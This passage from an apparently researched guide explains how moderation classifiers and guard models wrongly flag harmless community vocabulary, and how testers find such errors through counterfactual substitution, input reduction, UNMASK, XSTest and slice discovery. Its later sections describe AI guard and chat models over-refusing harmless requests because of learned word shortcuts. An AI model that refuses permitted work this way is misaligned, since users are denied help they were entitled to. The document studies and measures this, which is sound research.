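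The claim that classifiers wrongly flag alternative fashion and song lyrics rests on analogy. Both use words that also appear in sexual or violent material, as queer slang and chess commentary do, and a classifier could learn the same kind of shortcut from them. Bluesky's errors included pop album covers, but those are pictures too. The latex example is invented, so it isn't evidence that a real classifier has learned to flag the word.

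### How filtering could make the next dataset worse

Wrong flags can also affect future classifiers. Suppose developers use a biased filter to clean the text for a new language model. The model is then trained on fewer harmless uses of a community's words, and the uses that remain may be more hostile on average. A classifier built on that model could link the words with harm more strongly, and developers could use it to filter the next corpus. Researchers have shown parts of this loop but still only infer others.

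Google researchers built C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, to train a language model, and they excluded every page containing a word from a public blocklist. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed.

Dolma's builders used trained classifiers, which can use more of the sentence than a blocklist can. The 7.8% error rate on queer slang suggests that some harmless text was still removed, although the amount depends on the threshold the builders chose. Filtering remains common, as the 2026 image dataset MONET shows, and it can wrongly exclude art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that three image detectors wrongly flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of a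 set of censored contemporary artworks.

A toxicity filter can change a dataset's mix of subjects even if every label is correct. If a developer dropped every English conversation labeled toxic from WildChat, fiction would fall from 34% of the dataset to 27%.

Whether the remaining uses are more hostile depends on which uses the filter removes faster:

hostile uses / harmless uses (after) = hostile uses / harmless uses (before) × (1 − *f*_hostile) / (1 − *f*_harmless)

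Here *f* is the share of each kind that the filter removes. The hostile share rises only if the filter removes harmless uses at a higher rate than hostile ones. In the test with 790 sentences of queer slang, Dolma's filter and HateBERT would both remove harmful sentences at a higher rate than harmless ones. Dolma's filter would leave 279 harmful sentences and 370 harmless ones, which lowers the harmful share from 50% to 43%. HateBERT would lower it to 22%, but it would also remove almost a third of the harmless sentences. A model trained on the filtered text would get less queer slang, but a smaller share of that slang would be hostile.

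In the audit of reclaimed slurs, nearly all the systems had a negative kappa for the slur against Black people, meaning that they labeled a larger share of the reclaimed posts "derogatory" than of the derogatory ones. Filtering a corpus with one of these systems would therefore make the remaining posts slightly more hostile overall. This is an inference from 100 posts, and the audit did not include filtering a corpus.

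A filter can also change how much of a dataset each group wrote. On the invented fashion forum, the classifier flagged 76 of the 190 harmless posts that mention latex. Suppose that people who wear latex wrote 150 of those posts and outsiders, some of them joking, wrote the other 40. Wearers also mention talc and polish, so the classifier flags 72 of their posts but only 4 by outsiders. If someone uses the forum as training text and drops the flagged posts, the outsiders' share of these harmless posts rises from 21% to 32%, and the text contains less of what wearers say about their own clothes.

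Veloso and colleagues tested whether filtering makes a model worse at a community's language. They measured how well a one-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing each slang term. They found no significant correlation between a term's toxicity score and how well the model predicted those sentences. If the toxicity filter had removed too much slang, the model should have been worst at the terms with the highest scores. This counts against toxicity filters as the main cause of poor performance on slang, at least for this corpus. The model was worse at terms that scored low on Dolma's quality filter, which is meant to remove badly written text. That filter may have removed too much text containing them, or casual sentences may be hard to predict and also look badly written.

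Another of their experiments suggests that the remaining text could be hostile. They compared models trained on 25 different corpora and found that those better at predicting queer slang tended to show more bias against queer people on a standard test. The researchers suspect that much of the queer slang in the corpora comes from hostile writers or outsiders. The correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance.

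They then further trained a similar model on part of their own collection of harmless sentences, and its bias score fell for every group in the test. This shows that harmless examples can lower a model's bias score, but not that filters had removed such examples from the original corpora.

The last step, from a skewed language model to a more biased classifier, is the least certain, because researchers still disagree about how much of a language model's bias survives fine-tuning. But errors can also reach a new classifier directly through its labels. WildChat's toxic labels come partly from Detoxify, which wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless sentences in the test of queer slang. A developer who trains on those labels without checking them teaches the new classifier to repeat Detoxify's mistakes.

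## Testing suspect words by counterfactual substitution

Counterfactual substitution tests whether a particular word caused a classifier to flag a post. The tester replaces the word with another that leaves the correct label unchanged, keeps the rest of the sentence the same, and checks whether the score changes. This helps when a post contains several suspect words. A wrongly flagged post about a latex dress, for example, may also mention talc or repeat a phrase that sellers of adult videos use, so "latex" may not be the cause. Markov and colleagues illustrate the method with film reviews. If a classifier scores "a short and moving film" differently from "a short and moving movie", the noun caused the difference, even though neither noun expresses praise or criticism.

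The test requires only a classifier's scores, so people outside the company that built the classifier can run it, as Yue and Vance did when they changed "you" to "they". The test's main weakness is that it covers only the words on the tester's list.

### Choosing the words

Community members can write the list of suspect words, or the tester can take it from a glossary, as researchers did when measuring errors on queer slang. A glossary includes words that outsiders wouldn't think of, but it doesn't show which words a classifier reacts to, and small subcultures may not have a glossary.

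Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found suspect words without a glossary. They scored 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and the Philippines, with Perspective. For each country, they listed the words that were unusually common in tweets scored as toxic, correcting for very rare and very common words. To keep swear words used everywhere from dominating the lists, they kept only words that were also more frequent in that country's toxic tweets than in the toxic tweets of all seven countries combined. The final lists ranged from 260 words for Jamaica to 666 for India.

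The same comparison would work with fandoms or hobbies in place of countries. Although nobody was looking for fan slang, the Philippine list already contains words such as "stans" (devoted fans), "sasaeng" (a fan who stalks a pop star) and "delulu" (delusional, often about a celebrity).

A word on the list may have caused high scores, or it may occur in tweets that score high for other reasons. To test which was true, Ghosh and colleagues wrote 33 short sentences containing "person" or "people". Some were mild, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", which scored 0.12. Others were hostile, such as "I hate person", which scored 0.76. They replaced "person" or "people" with each noun or name from the lists, recorded the scores, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the words into four groups by their effect. The table shows the Indian results.

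| Effect on the sentences' scores | Examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raises them, most of all in the middle of the range | "muslim", "hindu", "feminist" | The model wrongly links the word with toxicity |
| Raises nearly all of them to a very high level | "morons", "bastards" | The model recognises an insult |
| Raises the low scores but hardly changes the high ones | "corrupt", "presstitute" (an insult for journalists) | The model has only a weak link between the word and toxicity |
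| Changes them very little | "wife", "congi" (an insult for supporters of the Congress Party) | The word is harmless, or the model doesn't know the insult |

Among the Philippine fan words, "delulu" fell into the group with little effect, so its frequency in toxic tweets probably had other causes. "Idols" fell into a different group, along with "stalker".

These sentences suit words for people. The word "latex" doesn't fit in a sentence about going to the movies with someone, so testing the name of a material or a music genre requires new sentences. Chance and Chang report that platforms are replacing Perspective with language models, but the method works with any classifier that returns a score.

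### Deleting text until the score falls

Another way to find suspect words is to take texts that a classifier scores as harmful and remove everything that isn't needed for a high score. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used this technique, called input reduction, on the training data of the company's 2022 moderation model. They removed tokens (words or parts of words) from each example until the score dropped below 0.8. The average example shrank from 722.3 characters to 15.9. Two or three words were usually enough for a high score.

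The researchers then compared these key tokens with the verdicts of outside moderation services and with keyword lists, and inferred that about 97% were truly unsafe. They read the other 3% themselves and found several faults. Full stops contributed to scores. Some of the reduced texts were still long and close to the original, which suggested the model had memorised the example. The model also handled disguised spelling poorly. When someone put spaces between the letters of an insult, the reduction left only the last two letters.

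The 97% is encouraging for the model as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the model treats any particular community fairly. An outside service may have learned the same shortcut from similar web data. If both systems classified "latex" as sexual, the word would count toward the 97% even though both were wrong. A fault that affects one small scene would also barely change the percentage.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes almost the opposite procedure. GPT-4o removes the explicitly harmful words from harmful requests used in safety training and keeps the rest. The remaining wording is harmless, but a model may have learned to link it with refusal. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to these leftovers than the harmless requests they answered were. A tester looking for community vocabulary should search such leftovers, because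 "latex" could easily remain after someone deletes the explicit words from a pornographic advertisement.

Testers who can inspect a model's internals can find suspect words without starting from a list. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) scores every word in a vocabulary by how far it shifts a chat model's internal state along a direction linked to refusal, then checks the ranking against the model's behaviour. Adding a single word, such as "poetic" or "whimsical", to an otherwise unchanged request made the model less likely to refuse. Few people would have thought to test those words.

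Some guard models list the words that led to their verdicts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard model that writes out the best case for a harmless reading of a prompt and the best case for a harmful one before classifying it. If it classifies the prompt as unsafe, it also lists the words or phrases responsible. The researchers tested whether the verdicts depended on the listed phrases and concluded that they did. The phrases listed for wrongly flagged prompts would be good first candidates for substitution.

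### Measuring the change

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, proposed the usual measure, the counterfactual token fairness gap. For a sentence *x*, it is the average difference between its score and the scores of its altered versions *x*′:

gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|

Here *f* is the classifier's score, and the vertical bars mean that increases and decreases both count as positive. The gap for a dataset is the average over all sentences with at least one valid altered version.

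Garg and colleagues trained a neural network on 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. It gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. The same sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian". The researchers then swapped 35 identity words for one another in real comments from a different forum. The swaps changed the score by an average of 0.140 for non-toxic comments and 0.241 for toxic ones.

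Suppose that the invented fashion forum tests its classifier in the same way, using "cotton" as the replacement.

| Invented harmless sentence | With "latex" | With "cotton" | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How should I store a ___ dress? | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| I wore my ___ skirt to the concert. | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Museum staff wear ___ gloves to handle old photographs. | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

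The mean gap is 0.37. At the forum's threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the first two sentences when they mention latex but not when they mention cotton, so the word changes two of the three decisions.

The third sentence's score hardly changes. In a naive Bayes model, the swap would shift the log-odds of every sentence by the same amount, so this classifier must be using the surrounding words too. A tester who tried only sentences about gloves would have concluded that the word had little effect on the score. The forum should also swap "cotton" for "linen" in the same sentences. If that changed the scores by nearly as much, the classifier would be unstable in general rather than especially sensitive to "latex".

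*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) defines four measures that separate the direction of a change, its size and its effect on decisions. The last column applies them to the three invented sentences, with the "cotton" versions as the originals.

| Measure | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---:|
| ScoreSens | Average change in score when a given word goes in, keeping plus and minus signs | +0.37 |
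| ScoreDev | Standard deviation of a sentence's scores across the words tried, averaged over sentences | 0.18 |
| ScoreRange | Highest minus lowest score across the words tried, averaged over sentences | 0.37 |
| LabelDist | Of the sentences flagged in either version, the share flagged in only one | 1.0 |

LabelDist is the Jaccard distance between two sets. If *A* contains the sentences that the classifier flags in their original form and *B* those that it flags after the swap, then

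LabelDist = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The value of 1.0 in the example means that no flag survived the swap.

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested a toxicity model on 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, replacing a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. In the Reddit comments, the average effect of a name on the toxicity score was small, ranging from a fall of almost 0.02 to a rise of just over 0.03. But the highest and lowest scores for the same comment differed by more than 0.10 on average. Of the comments that the model flagged in either version, it flagged 10% to 40% in only one, depending on the threshold (a LabelDist of 0.10 to 0.40).

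The average gap can be small even when many decisions change, because many comments score near the threshold. A platform that blocks posts should therefore measure both the average gap and the decisions that change at its own threshold. LabelDist can exaggerate a problem at high thresholds, where a model flags so few comments that a handful of changed decisions is a large share of them.

A classifier with a small gap can still be inaccurate. One that scored every sentence in the invented test at 0.9 would have a gap of zero but would wrongly flag all of them.

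### When a swap is invalid

A change in score after a substitution is a fault only if the correct label stays the same. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a toxicity classifier should score the two differently. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that comparing someone to Hitler isn't the same as comparing them to Gandhi.

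Garg and colleagues expected this problem to be rarer in non-toxic comments, because swapping one identity word for another usually doesn't make a harmless sentence hostile. They therefore reported results for toxic and non-toxic comments separately and relied mainly on the non-toxic ones. The larger gap of 0.241 for toxic comments probably includes many score changes that were correct. When they trained a model to ignore which identity word a comment contained, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, changing the identity word would have changed the correct label. The problem can still occur in non-toxic comments, since replacing "black power" with "white power" can turn a harmless comment into a toxic one.

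Swaps that should change the verdict are a useful separate test. OpenAI's testers expected their model to treat "I hate black people!" but not "I hate black cats!" as hateful. Markov and colleagues report that the model instead gave high hate and violence scores to text containing words such as "black". Swapping only one group of people for another wouldn't have revealed this, because every version would have scored high.

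A swap can also produce an odd sentence. Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" gives a statement that few people would write, and the classifier might give it a high score because it is strange. Garg and colleagues limited their test to comments of at most ten tokens because short sentences are more likely to make sense after a swap. In the invented forum, "cotton" makes sense in a question about storing a dress but not in one about shining it with silicone spray.

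Finally, the word may have another meaning. "Latex paint" is a water-based wall paint, and LaTeX is a program for typesetting scientific papers, so replacing "latex" with "cotton" makes no sense in either case. Software that converts text to lower case before looking for suspect words, as Ghosh and colleagues' did, loses the capital letters that distinguish the program from the material. These sentences still belong in the test, because a classifier with a "latex" shortcut may flag them too, but they need a replacement that fits their own meaning, such as "acrylic" for the paint and "Word" for the program.

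Language models can write more natural alternatives. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compares two instructions for this. Under the first, the model must change only the words for social groups and preserve the meaning. Under the second, it may also change other words, as long as the sentence makes sense and stays equally toxic. The second instruction can fix the problem with "church", but any change in score could then come from the extra edits. The experiment that put different topics and speakers before a comment had a similar weakness.

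### Human judges and control words

People who know the community should check the swaps before anyone interprets the scores. Ghosh and colleagues' survey is a good model. They recruited 25 people in each country and asked them to sort 60 words into "inoffensive", "sometimes offensive", "highly offensive" and "don't know this word". Ten of the words were controls with known answers. The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who got more than three controls wrong, which removed people who were guessing or not paying attention.

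For India, the raters found words like "muslim", which had raised Perspective's scores, no more offensive than words that had little effect on the scores. This confirmed that the increases were errors. For Nigeria, the raters found the words that the researchers had expected to be harmless more offensive than those with little effect. These included "feminist" and "africans", but also "junkie" and "maggot". Without local raters, the researchers would have reported some reasonable scores as errors.

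Ghosh and colleagues couldn't recruit raters in Jamaica for their survey, and they suspected that their Indian raters were mostly middle class. A survey of a subculture could have similar gaps if only its moderators and most active members reply.

Besides rating single words, members of the invented forum would need to judge each swap in a full sentence, because the rest of the sentence can change what a word means. The tester could show them both versions of each sentence, in random order and without the classifier's scores. Members would answer whether either version breaks the forum's rule, whether both sound natural, and whether the tested word has the intended meaning. Control pairs, some plainly harmless in both versions and others in which the swap adds an explicit sexual request, would again catch careless answers. Only pairs that members consider harmless and natural in both versions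 would go into the test.

### UNMASK: an automated test

UNMASK, the pipeline that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, chooses the cues, edits the texts and tests the classifier without human labels beyond those already in the training data. For toxicity, it works as follows:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 news-site comments in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns that recur. Each pattern comes with a short piece of code that detects it, for example by checking for any of several religious words. This produced 1,695 suggestions.
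2. **Clean the list.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each piece of code does what its description claims, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. The pipeline merges near-duplicates, which left 223 patterns.
3. **Replicate the statistics.** The pipeline tests which patterns go with toxic labels in 70% of the comments, allowing for the large number of tests, and repeats the test on the other 30%. A pattern has to raise the odds of a toxic label by at least half in both parts. A score that combines strength, frequency and precision then selects the top ten.
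4. **Screen for reliance.** The trained classifier labels comments that contain a pattern but aren't toxic. If it calls them toxic more often than comparable comments without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the next step.
5. **Edit and verify.** GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove the pattern while keeping the label the same. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
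6. **Run a paired test.** The classifier scores each comment before and after editing. The pipeline concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern if the toxic probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test finds the fall statistically significant.

The paired test looks at the average of

Δ*p* = *p*(toxic | edited comment) − *p*(toxic | original comment)

Comparing each comment with its own edited version removes the effect of differences between comments, which is much larger than the effect of most words.

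Both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on all ten toxicity patterns. Six of the ten appear here.

| Pattern removed | Change for BERT (points) | Change for RoBERTa (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Words for sexual orientations | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
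| Interjections and exclamations | −24.3 | −28.4 |

These large effects overstate what each pattern does on its own. When a comment contained several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the fall in score reflects all of them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore ran a stricter test on BERT that removed one pattern and kept the others. The effect was statistically significant for nine patterns but not for interjections (p = 0.068), which may affect the score only in combination with other cues.

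The edits mostly preserved the labels. One reviewer read 50 edited comments and found that the label had changed in only one. In another task, where the model judges how two sentences relate, it had changed in five of 50 edited examples. Those five included edits such as "never" to "rarely", which soften a sentence slightly. Softening a hostile comment in this way would lower its toxicity score even if the classifier had no shortcut.

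The test also can't establish that relying on a pattern is wrong, so someone still has to decide which patterns are legitimate. Removing insults caused the largest fall, but an insult is real evidence of toxicity. As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the pipeline on film reviews, where they expected it to find no shortcuts because words such as "superb" and "awful" are legitimate signs of a reviewer's opinion. None of the 13 patterns that could be tested had a significant effect on BERT. This suggests that the pipeline doesn't report shortcuts everywhere, but it is hard to reconcile with the result for insults, which indicate toxicity much as those words indicate opinion.

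For community vocabulary, the comparison with simple word counts is more important. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by their PMI with toxicity, the top ten were all insults and included none of the eight identities that the dataset's builders had marked. UNMASK's ten patterns covered six of the eight, missing only "male" and "female". Insults nearly always have a stronger link with toxicity than the names of religions do, so a short list from such a ranking leaves the religions out. A pattern can also combine many related words that are each too rare or too weakly linked with toxicity to stand out.

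A tester who looks only at the top of a PMI list may therefore miss the words that cause false positives. UNMASK might miss them too, because a word that appears in one comment in 10,000 will probably not appear in a sample of 5,000. GPT-4o must also identify a set of unfamiliar words as belonging together, which is easier for religions than for the vocabulary of a costume scene. UNMASK also misses patterns of topic or style that a short piece of code can't detect, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge.

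Rare patterns are hard to test even if the pipeline finds them. In the sentence-pair task, the pattern most strongly linked to a label, at ten times the usual odds, showed no significant effect on either classifier. The researchers had only 27 different edited examples of it, and they calculated that a test that small had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they measured. A community word that shows no significant effect in such a test may therefore still affect the classifier. In the invented forum example, testers can avoid this problem by starting with the word and collecting enough harmless sentences that contain it.

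### XSTest

Developers of guard models rarely test substitutions for particular communities. Many use XSTest, a 2024 set of prompts that checks whether a model overreacts to alarming words. It has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones (*When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, 2026). One harmless prompt asks how to kill a process, meaning stop a computer program. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) quotes another, about how not to "bomb" a school test. The harmful prompts use similar words for real threats, so a model can't do well by ignoring the words.

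A related test reverses counterfactual substitution by keeping the alarming word and changing the context and the correct label. A model that does well on both the harmful and the harmless examples can tell these uses of the word apart.

Some recent guard models do well. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a small guard model that checks the answers of AI systems. On a version of XSTest made up of answers, the model wrongly flagged 5.4% of the harmless ones and missed 6.4% of the harmful ones. Both figures were 14.1% for the model it was built from. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports no false positives for a guard model for Indian languages, but the model let through about 41% of the harmful prompts. It may have avoided false positives largely because it flags very little.

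The same trade-off appears on other benchmarks. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless text and missed 34.5% of harmful text, while ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 3.8% and missed 50.2%. WildGuard wrongly flagged more, 13.1%, but missed only 10.9%. These are averages over several benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable with the XSTest figures.

Updating the underlying language model can also change a guard's results, even if the guard's settings stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, one of them flagged XSTest's harmless prompts 2.18 times as often at the same threshold. For an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the figure was 2.72 times. Developers therefore can't assume that a false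 positive rate measured before an update still holds afterward.

The number of prompts limits the precision of any XSTest result. With 250 prompts, each percentage point of the false positive rate represents two or three prompts. A model that makes no errors on them could still have a true rate of about 1.2% on prompts of the same kind.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the idea to 580 prompts, 340 of them harmless, and increases the number of prompt types from 10 to 12. A larger set gives more precise rates, but it still measures only the kinds of confusion its builders chose to include.

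### Why "kill a Python process" doesn't test community vocabulary

"Kill" has two common meanings, and the next few words show which one applies. Language models are trained on many programming questions about killing processes, so they have had many chances to learn the harmless meaning. A prompt about killing a Python process therefore tests whether the model can choose between two familiar meanings.

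Unlike ambiguous words, "latex" means the same thing in a question about storing a dress and in the title of a pornographic video. A classifier treats the word as suspect only because of an association it learned in training. The same is true of "furry" and of many names of costumes and music genres.

The alarming words in XSTest are also easy for people to guess. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), XSTest's labels should cause few disputes because its builders chose harmless prompts with clear contexts. But the leftovers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* contained no openly harmful words, and models still refused harmless requests that resembled them. A model could learn to handle "kill", "bomb" and "shoot" correctly and keep all its shortcuts based on words that nobody considers dangerous.

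A good XSTest score can depend on a shortcut. Many of the harmless prompts are questions, and WildGuard, for example, had learned to treat question words as signs of safety. This shortcut is less likely to help with forum posts in which fans describe a costume, because they don't usually write in questions.

A community needs its own version of the test. Members of the invented forum could write harmless posts about buying, washing and wearing latex, then make a copy of each with "latex" changed to "cotton". If the classifier flags a harmless post with "latex" but not its "cotton" version, the word caused the flag. If it flags both, something else in the post did. Members could also write sexual requests that use "latex" and break the rule, to check whether the classifier still catches real violations containing the word.

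## Finding unexpected error groups with slice discovery

Counterfactual substitution tests only the words someone has listed. Members of the invented forum know to include "latex", but an auditor unfamiliar with the community might not. Slice discovery instead starts from the classifier's errors and looks for slices of the data where they are unusually common. A slice is a subset that someone can describe in words, such as posts about mending costumes.

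Most methods for text and images follow the same steps:

1. A model turns each labelled example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for examples with similar content.
2. An algorithm groups examples that resemble each other in content and in how the classifier handled them.
3. A person or a language model describes what the examples in a group share.
4. The auditor collects new examples that fit the description and measures the error rate on them.

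If the data is already in a table, the auditor can skip the embedding. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which combines a table's columns into conditions and looks for those under which a model does badly. One test model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Its average loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions, was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for people with doctorates.

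A slice like "education = doctorate" is self-explanatory, but *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that searching for such slices depends on someone having recorded the right categories. A forum post has no column for whether it is about costumes.

### Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs no such categories. It embeds photographs with CLIP, which assigns similar numbers to a picture and a phrase that describes it. An ordinary text-embedding model would work for forum posts, because the posts and their descriptions are both text.

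Domino groups the examples with a mixture model. The model assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden slices, and that each slice has its own typical content, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. Fitting the model means finding the slices that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

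Here zᵢ is the embedding of example *i*, yᵢ is its true label, ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction, and P(Sⱼ) is the share of the data in slice *j*. The embeddings in a slice follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around its centre. The last two factors are the share of examples in the slice with label yᵢ and the share with prediction ŷᵢ.

The fitting alternates between two steps. Given the current slices, the algorithm calculates how probable it is that each example belongs to each slice:

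rᵢⱼ = (the product above for slice *j*) / (the sum of that product over all slices)

It then recalculates each slice's centre, spread and shares, counting each example in proportion to rᵢⱼ. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

The exponent γ controls how much errors count compared with content. Suppose two equally large slices contain only harmless posts, and the classifier flags 25% of one and 2% of the other. If a flagged post's content fits both equally well, the post is 12.5 times as likely to belong to the first slice when γ is 1, and about 93 billion times as likely when γ is 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used. A high γ therefore groups errors even when their subjects differ, while a low γ groups posts by subject whether or not the classifier flagged them. The researchers advise lowering γ when the slices make no sense and raising it when the slices' error rates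 are unremarkable.

The starting point also matters. When the researchers started from groups based on content alone, the slices mixed false positives with correct predictions. They therefore start each slice almost entirely from one kind of result, for example harmless posts that the classifier flagged. They fit 25 slices and rank them by the gap between labels and predictions:

dⱼ = Σ_c |p̂ⱼ(c) − pⱼ(c)|

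Here pⱼ(c) is the share of slice *j* with true label *c*, and p̂ⱼ(c) is the share the classifier assigns to *c*. If all the posts in a slice are harmless and the classifier flags 25% of them, the gap is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a slice with ten false positives and ten false negatives scores 0. An auditor who includes only harmless posts avoids this problem.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings, subtracts the average for its most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. In one experiment, the candidate phrases came from the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. With such a list, Domino couldn't name an obscure costume style even if it had found the right posts.

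Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a trained model, each with a known slice on which the model had poor accuracy. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For the photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice. The 36% figure may understate Domino's performance, because a trained model can have other weaknesses that nobody labelled. Still, Domino missed most of the known slices, so an empty result doesn't prove that a classifier has no shortcuts.

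When the researchers had made a label correlate with an irrelevant attribute in photographs, a simpler method worked better than the mixture model. It treated each type of result as one slice, with all the false positives together. A moderation team should therefore read a sample of its false positives before setting up anything more elaborate.

### Searching the classifier's own representation

Domino needs only a classifier's predictions, so outsiders can use it. Two earlier methods search the numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer, just before its decision.

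GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), divides each class into clusters using the numbers in a trained classifier's last hidden layer. For a safety classifier, this would mean clustering harmless and harmful posts separately. GEORGE then trains a new classifier to do better on the cluster where performance is worst. Sohoni and colleagues justify searching this layer by noting that the classifier's decision depends only on its numbers, so if the classifier flags one group of posts more often than another, the two groups must have different distributions of these numbers.

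d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, don't divide up the whole dataset. Their method looks for one region of the layer where the average loss is high. Each example gets a weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where xᵢ is the example's position, μ is the region's centre and τ sets how narrow the region is. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, while keeping the region above a minimum size. Unlike Domino, it doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, because both produce a high loss.

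The researchers ran Spotlight on a classifier that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. The first region it found contained Spanish reviews, which the classifier consistently called negative because it was trained only on English. They noticed this by listing words that were unusually common in the region, after reading the reviews had proved less helpful. Sorting the reviews by loss would not have revealed the problem, since nearly all the highest-loss reviews were mislabeled.

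*Domino* also compares searching for slices in the classifier's own layer with searching in outside embeddings. For photographs, the classifier's layer did almost 15 percentage points worse, measured by the share of the ten examples most strongly assigned to a slice that really belonged to it. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned a correlation. A classifier that relies on an attribute has to represent it, so its own layer is a reasonable place to look for a shortcut.

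### Language models that propose and name slices

A language model can write its own description of a slice instead of choosing from a list of phrases. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) uses two language models. One describes a cluster of text that a classifier often gets wrong, and the other checks whether the description fits at least 80% of the cluster and no more than 20% of the text outside it. If it doesn't, the first model revises the description. People who saw the descriptions were over 25% more effective at identifying the classifier's biases than people who saw only examples.

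Once the auditor has a description, they need to find all the posts that match it. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, use a language model for this too. Their main example is a toxicity classifier that someone suspects of misjudging comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, while a language model can include them. But a comment about Turkish politics isn't necessarily about Muslims, so someone has to check which comments the model includes. For latex costumes, the same approach could find posts about a "rubber catsuit" that never use the word "latex".

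In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested how few human judgments are needed to identify a slice of toxicity data. An algorithm chooses a comment, a person says whether it belongs to the slice, and the algorithm uses the answer to choose the next one. The method worked best when the algorithm chose the comments it classified with the least confidence. For the slice of comments with "disagree" reactions from readers, 250 judgments out of a possible 12,504 were enough for 85.8% accuracy.

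Simple classifiers recognised slices defined by an identity, such as comments about Christians, with high accuracy after a few hundred judgments, but made little progress on "disagree" or "sad" with fewer than 1,000. The researchers attributed the difference to the words that comments about an identity share, so the method may also suit communities with a distinctive vocabulary. However, they took the slices from categories that people had already defined. The experiment therefore shows that a person can mark out a known group with little labelling, but does not show whether the method would find a group that nobody expected.

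*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2026) describes a tool that may suit small groups better. It splits a classifier's internal state into many separate features, only a few of which are active for any one text. In a news classifier, one feature was linked to science and technology articles that the model had misclassified as business. Another responded to mentions of two Nintendo game systems. If a feature can be that narrow, a small hobby's vocabulary might have its own feature even when there are too few posts to form a cluster. Some of the features in the tool's rankings were spurious or hard to interpret, so someone still has to read the texts behind them.

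Several recent methods for images have a language model or a list of concepts suggest where to look:

- *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks a model which object attributes and image conditions are likely to cause trouble, then searches for matching images.
- *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups images by their scores for named concepts, so a slice is easy to describe. It works less well if the concepts are noisy or incomplete.
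- *LADDER* (2024) has a language model suggest attributes that may be missing from the misclassified images, then checks whether the error rate is higher without them.

Looking for what is missing could also help with text. WildGuard, which associates question marks with safety, might wrongly flag posts because they contain no question.

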